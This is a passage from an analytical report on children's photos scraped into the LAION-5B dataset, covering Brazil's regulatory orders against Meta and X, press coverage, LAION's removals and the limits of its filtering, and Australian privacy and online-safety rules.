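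The ANPD applied these rules to Meta on 2 July 2024. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, including photos and their captions. The ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on personal data from Brazil and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for noncompliance.

The ANPD reasoned that users had shared their public posts mainly to keep in touch with family and friends, often years before the policy changed, and could not reasonably have expected Meta to train AI on them. Lima and Augustini connect this to purpose limitation, the rule that personal data shared for one purpose may not be freely reused for another. The ANPD also objected that Brazilians had to go through eight steps to opt out, compared with three clicks in the European Union, and that Meta had not explained how the training would benefit children.

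Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) welcomed the order as consistent with Brazilian law. In Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024), Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology think tank in Rio de Janeiro, argued that the ANPD had created a perverse incentive by punishing Meta for announcing what other companies did without saying so. LAION makes a similar point about its own dataset, which HRW could examine only because LAION had published it.

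The ANPD upheld the order on 10 July but lifted most of it on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users and simplify the opt-out. It kept the ban on using data from people under 18 and continued its main inquiry. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ANPD did not explain in its August decision how Meta would exclude children's data or what would happen to any data Meta had already used.

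The ANPD next acted against X, formerly Twitter, which it had been investigating since July 2024 over the training of its chatbot Grok on users' posts, according to Agência Brasil (2024). In December it gave X five working days to stop using under-18s' data for this training. X also had to disable data sharing for those users, as MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024) reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*, which names the wrong company in its title, adds that X had to delete the words "for any purpose" from its terms. Under purpose limitation, a company cannot reserve the right to use personal data however it likes.

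The inquiry into X appears to have still been open in January 2026, when the ANPD (2026) mentioned it in a technical note on sexualised fakes that people were making with Grok. X had told the inquiry that it guarded against memorisation, but the safeguards it described covered only text. In the note, the ANPD applies purpose limitation to photos that people had made public themselves. These people had not posted their photos to be turned into sexual images, so the new use was incompatible with the original sharing. The ANPD also treats a fake of an identifiable person as that person's data, so the law covers a model's output as well as its training data.

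Neither order dealt with LAION or with a dataset scraped from many websites. Meta and X were using posts from their own platforms, where they could change the policies and offer opt-outs. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the first Meta decision did not address whether data from elsewhere on the web would be treated differently. The argument about expectations seems at least as strong for a family blog, since its author had no relationship with LAION.

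Human Rights Watch (HRW) has linked the Meta order to its own work. The day after the order, Han wrote in HRW's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* that two of the ANPD's arguments, one on children's privacy and one on purpose limitation, "reflected" HRW's recommendations. HRW later told the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that the decision "follows" its research.

The order came three weeks after the Brazilian release, but a letter from the consumer group Idec (2024) was a more immediate trigger. Idec had written to the ANPD about Meta's new policy on 26 June, and Lima and Augustini say that Idec prompted the regulator to act. HRW's June release argued that the photos had been somewhat private, but it did not mention purpose limitation, which was already part of Brazilian law. HRW may have added to the pressure on the ANPD, but it has not shown that it influenced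 the decision. HRW was more careful about the X order. Its *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* mentions the June findings as background and does not claim that they led to the ban.

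## Who should protect the photos: parents, developers or governments

Wired, Ars Technica and Fortune covered the Brazilian photos in June 2024, and Australian outlets followed in July. LAION had withdrawn the dataset by then, so journalists could not easily check the findings and relied on HRW's releases, interviews with Han and LAION's replies. Several stories made the families sound more careful about privacy than the evidence showed, which matters for the argument over who should have protected the photos.

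### What the press reported

The outlets stressed different things. According to Xataka On's *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children*, Wired reported that the Brazilian photos came from parenting blogs and little-watched YouTube videos. LAION spokesman Nathan Tyler told Ars Technica that removing the images was slow and ineffective. In Fortune, Roytburg focused on Brazilian law and on who in the supply chain was responsible. *Human Rights Watch*, from the German outlet heise online, compared the case with how Meta, Google and OpenAI collect web data.

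In Australia, Information Age published LAION's fullest reply. For *Photos of Aussie kids scraped, used by popular AI tool*, Dudley-Nicholson interviewed the bioethicist Evie Kendal and the head of a children's charity, who wanted the law changed. Kendal said that parents who agree to a picture on a school website have not agreed to its use in an AI dataset.

Some of the errors were small. Cyber Daily's *Human Rights Watch finds photos of Aussie kids in AI training dataset* (2024) reported the 190 photos as "190 Australian children". This understated the finding, because HRW later counted 362 Australian children in the images it had reported. heise online wrote of "masses of photos" of Brazilian children, which is probably true of the dataset but not of the 170 photos Han found.

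Fortune's headline described AI models as "illegally training on real children". The article's only basis for "illegally" is Han's reading of Brazil's consent rule, which is stricter than the regulator's. No court or regulator had ruled on LAION. JURIST's *Photos of Australian children used illicitly to train AI tools, HRW reports* (2024) has a similar problem with "illicitly", because the story reports a lack of knowledge and consent but no breach of any law.

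The claim about privacy settings was more misleading. Ars Technica wrote in a July headline that parents had used "strict privacy settings", and Scripps News wrote that photos posted "to various platforms" under such settings had ended up in the dataset. HRW's only example was the unlisted YouTube video, but it encouraged the mistake by writing that the dataset contained photos from "sources that had taken steps to protect children's privacy".

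HRW wrote that many of the photos previously had "a measure of privacy", meaning that few people had seen them. Xataka On changed this to "certain privacy measures", which implies that the families had actively protected the photos. It then concluded that the parents of the two Perth preschoolers had taken steps to prevent anyone from identifying the boys. HRW reported no such steps, and the photo's caption gave both boys' full names.

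### The case for parents acting

Human Rights Watch caused some confusion about LAION's view of parents. It wrote in its Brazilian release that LAION held children and their guardians responsible for removing the photos from the internet, and considered removal the most effective protection against misuse. The Australian release evidently contained the same paraphrase at first, because Gizmodo Australia and Biometric Update's *Photos of Australian children found in AI training dataset, create deepfake risk* both repeated it.

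On 3 July 2024 Human Rights Watch (HRW) replaced the paraphrase with a quotation from LAION, which urged HRW "to reach out to the individuals or their guardians" and encourage them to take the content down. LAION said this would "help prevent its recirculation."

The quoted sentence is milder than the paraphrase. It is a request to HRW, and it does not assign responsibility to anyone or rank removal above other measures. HRW noted the change but did not explain it, and left the paraphrase in the Brazilian release.

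Still, the paraphrase was close to what LAION told journalists that week. It told Information Age that the most effective way to keep children safe was to take their content off the public internet. It added, "Parents should behave responsibly and not post private sensitive data related to their children". It also favoured awareness campaigns against "irresponsible posting".

LAION's practical argument is sound but limited. Removing a link from LAION-5B leaves the photo on its original site, where any other collector can find it, and most of those collectors will never publish their datasets. Taking the photo down stops all of them from copying it in future, whatever their policies or location.

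But this advice asks parents to control photos they often did not post. Schools and hired photographers uploaded some of the Australian pictures. In CHOICE, Katharine Kemp points out that daycare centres and sports clubs also photograph children, so a parent who posts nothing cannot avoid the problem entirely. She thinks parents have many good reasons to keep children's pictures offline but should not take all the blame.

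The advice also came too late for photos that collectors had already copied. When families uploaded the older ones, hardly anyone could have foreseen that software would be trained on them to generate images of children. Families who did not know about the dataset had no particular reason to delete them. HRW could perhaps have traced the few children whose names and schools appeared in the records, but not those for whom it had only a first name or a face.

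In answer to LAION, Han told Roytburg that families should not carry the burden of protecting children from a technology that is "fundamentally impossible to protect against". She also said that parents should be able to share pictures with family and friends without fearing that someone will use them against their children. "Fundamentally impossible" is too strong, because a photo that nobody posts is much harder to misuse. But her view of what families should have to do does not depend on that claim, because even if parents could prevent every misuse by posting nothing, it would not follow that they should have to.

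### What LAION removed, and when

LAION and HRW gave different accounts of the removal during the summer of 2024:

| Date | Account |
|---|---|
| 1 June | LAION promises HRW that it will remove the photos and send confirmation |
| 11 June | Fortune reports Tyler's statement that LAION is working on removals with HRW and others |
| Early July | LAION tells Information Age that it has removed the links to the Australian photos |
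| 9 July | HRW still has no confirmation from LAION |
| 30 August | LAION releases Re-LAION-5B without the links |
| September | HRW confirms that the photos it reported are gone |

Human Rights Watch gave the 9 July date in its evidence to the Australian Senate. Both sides may have been right, since LAION could have deleted the records from its working copy by early July without writing to HRW. Nobody outside LAION could check, because the dataset was still offline. Information Age wrote that LAION had taken the dataset down "briefly" and made it public again, but LAION did not re-release it until the end of August.

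In September, Human Rights Watch called the removal a positive step and proof that children's personal data can be taken out of a training dataset. But somebody first has to find each photo and send LAION the link. LAION also removed tens of millions of other records from Re-LAION-5B, which it chose by combining a score for sexual content with keywords from child protection organisations. That method would miss an ordinary picture of a birthday party, so photos of children that Han did not find are probably still in the dataset.

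LAION also gave people a way to clean old copies, which is to delete every record that is missing from the new version. So many records are missing that comparing the two versions does not reveal which links led to abuse images or which came from HRW. LAION urged every laboratory to clean its copy or switch to the new dataset, but it cannot force any of them to do so.

None of this changes a model that has already been trained on the photos. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers a little for each image, and the finished model runs without the dataset, so deleting a link leaves those numbers as they were. A developer could train a new model without the photo, but anyone who had downloaded an earlier version of Stable Diffusion would still have that version.

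### Whether developers can keep children out

Besides asking LAION to delete the links she had sent, Han asked it to keep children's data out of future datasets and to check regularly for such data and remove it. She told Roytburg that LAION had not responded to either of these further requests. Tyler did not address them directly, but said that LAION, as a nonprofit run by volunteers, would "do our part to help".

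Re-LAION-5B satisfies Han only in a narrow sense. It contains no new links, so it adds no new photos of children, but LAION announced no filter for such photos and no schedule for finding them. LAION wrote that an organisation with its resources could not fix all the information on the public web by itself.

Software would have to do most of this work, and LAION's experience with abuse images is discouraging. After the safety review, LAION concluded that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" and recommended also using lists of known files, but no such lists exist for family photos.

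The CommonPool audit by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of how a filter for children might perform. The dataset's face-blurring software missed human faces in about 4.5 percent of the sampled images in which Amazon's program had found a face. Judging whether a face belongs to a child is harder than finding it, especially with teenagers.

Suppose a filter recognises 95 percent of young children. According to a rough estimate from the same audit, about 1 percent of images in such a dataset show a child under 13, which in LAION-5B would be nearly 60 million. The filter would miss about 3 million of them. If it also mistook 5 percent of the images of adults for children, it would wrongly remove about 50 million more.

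Removing 95 percent of the photos would greatly improve a particular family's privacy, but it would do much less to prevent fakes. A model might learn to draw children quite well from 3 million pictures. Someone who has downloaded an open model can also train it further on children's photos, which would restore what the filter had removed. The girls in the Brazilian and Melbourne cases were old enough to have social media profiles, so a tool trained only on photos of adults could probably still have put their faces on adult bodies.

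It is also unclear which developer should run the filter. Rich Skrenta, the director of Common Crawl, had told the Associated Press that LAION was responsible for filtering what it took from the archive. LAION, in turn, points to the sites that host the photos, and had warned companies against using its unfiltered data in products.

The companies that train the models are best placed to protect the photos. They choose which records to use, they have to download the images anyway, and they usually have more money than a group of volunteers. That does not excuse LAION, which could have left out captions containing children's names, or at least tried to, before publishing the dataset.

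LAION's best argument against blaming it alone is that other people can inspect its datasets. It told Information Age that, unlike some organisations, it makes them "available for public scrutiny and safety checks". HRW agrees that its own research depended on this openness, and adds that the datasets AI companies build privately "continue to go unexamined".

However, the public list that let Han find the photos also let anyone else find them. Scrutiny was also slow, as Han's report came more than two years after LAION released the dataset. LAION now requires people to state their affiliation and agree to research use before they can download Re-LAION-5B, which keeps the dataset open to researchers while making casual browsing harder. Closed datasets don't expose the links publicly, but families can't learn whether their photos are in one, and a regulator would have to demand access to find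 out.

### What governments have been asked to do

HRW wants governments to ban scraping children's personal data into AI systems, to ban digitally replicating or manipulating a child's likeness without consent, and to give children who are harmed a way to seek justice. It told the Australian Senate that children and guardians cannot meaningfully consent to how AI developers handle children's data. In June 2024 the Australian government introduced a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes of adults, while such images of children remained abuse material under existing law. HRW objected that this approach punishes one misuse of children's data without protecting the data itself.

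A ban on scraping would apply to every collector under a country's jurisdiction, including those that keep their datasets secret. But a program that copies billions of images cannot by itself identify which ones show children, so collectors would have to use filters like the one above or take images only from sites that had permission to supply them. HRW has not said how accurate a filter would need to be to satisfy the law.

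Australia may already have some of the law it needs. The commissioner also judged the scraping by Clearview AI, Kemp's point of comparison, to be an unfair means of collection. Kemp adds that a collector must notify the people concerned, which is practically impossible when it copies images from all over the web. The maximum fine for a serious breach is the greatest of A$50 million, 30 percent of turnover or three times the benefit gained.

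#### Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code

HRW has put most of its hopes in a new set of rules under Australia's Privacy Act. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published a draft of the rules in March 2026. According to the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code*, the regulator must register the final version by 10 December 2026.

The draft, OAIC's *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), would impose several duties that bear on AI training:

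- A service may collect a child's personal information only if this is consistent with the child's best interests.
- Before using the information for a new purpose, it generally needs consent as well, from a parent if the child is under 15.
- Consent must be for a distinct purpose and lasts 12 months at most.
- A child, or the parent of a child under 15, can tell a service to destroy the information it holds, with some exceptions.

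Under the draft, a family photo-sharing app that wanted to train an image generator on its users' pictures would have to ask the parents of younger children for consent to that specific use, because a general clause in its terms would not be enough. Even if the parents agreed, the app would have to show that the training was consistent with the children's best interests. If the parents later withdrew their consent, the app could delete the photos, but the draft does not make clear whether it would also have to do anything about the trained model.

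The draft has no section on scraping or AI training. It applies to social media, messaging and other internet services that children are likely to use or that are mainly concerned with children's activities. OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* gives family photo-sharing apps and school management systems as examples, and explains that the rules apply only to the service itself, not to everything its owner does. A dataset for AI researchers does not fit that description well. The code could therefore stop an app from handing over a child's photos but do little to stop a collector from copying them off a school's public website.

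Others have noticed the gap. In its *Exposure Draft of the Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), the consumer body ACCAN asked the OAIC to state explicitly that the code covers AI systems that collect or process children's data. In *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for an explicit ban on scraping children's photos for AI training and a ban on replicating or manipulating children's likenesses. It left out the word "nonconsensual", which it had used in 2024. Read literally, the second ban would stop a parent from editing a child's birthday picture, which HRW presumably did not intend.

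#### Brazil's law and the advice to Australian schools

In September 2024, Brazil's Senate was about to debate a bill on children's rights online, which HRW supported as a chance to protect children's data. Brazil enacted it a year later. Like the Australian draft, the law applies to digital products and services that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use, so it too fits an app or a social network better than a dataset that only developers download.

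Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has focused on the people who post the photos. Its *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat* reports more than 100 complaints between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. Almost all involved pictures taken from schools' own websites or social media.

HRW said these complaints involved pupils as well as staff, and that the images included sexualised deepfakes. eSafety instead described mostly fake dance videos, face swaps, memes and invented stories about teachers and principals, and mentioned sexual deepfakes of children in schools as a separate problem. The people running the accounts were often believed to be current or former pupils. They would have taken the photos directly from the school's pages, so a ban on scraping for AI training would not have stopped them.

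eSafety's July advice to schools resembles LAION's advice to parents, but is more detailed and less reproachful. It says schools should ask what a photo adds, who can see it, whether consent is current and covers social media, and whether old pages still need to be public. They can crop a picture, take it from further away, leave out names, or share it in a closed group. eSafety warned that posting fewer photos, or none, reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because other public sources may still have pictures of the same people.

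eSafety has also acted against the tools themselves. It reported that seven of the most widely used "nudify" services in Australia, which make fake nude images from ordinary photos, had withdrawn from the country or taken steps to comply with its rules over the previous year. Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$54.6 million. Australia's Parliament has also passed a law that makes online services, including AI chatbot providers, responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material, as Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports.

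Action against these services is likely to help a girl whose classmate already has her photo more than cleaning a dataset would, because it makes the fake harder to produce. Such action does nothing for the Perth preschoolers, whose names and photo LAION had published in a list that others could copy. To protect them, the preschool or whoever wrote the caption would have had to leave out their names, or LAION would have had to filter them out, either by choice or because a law required it.
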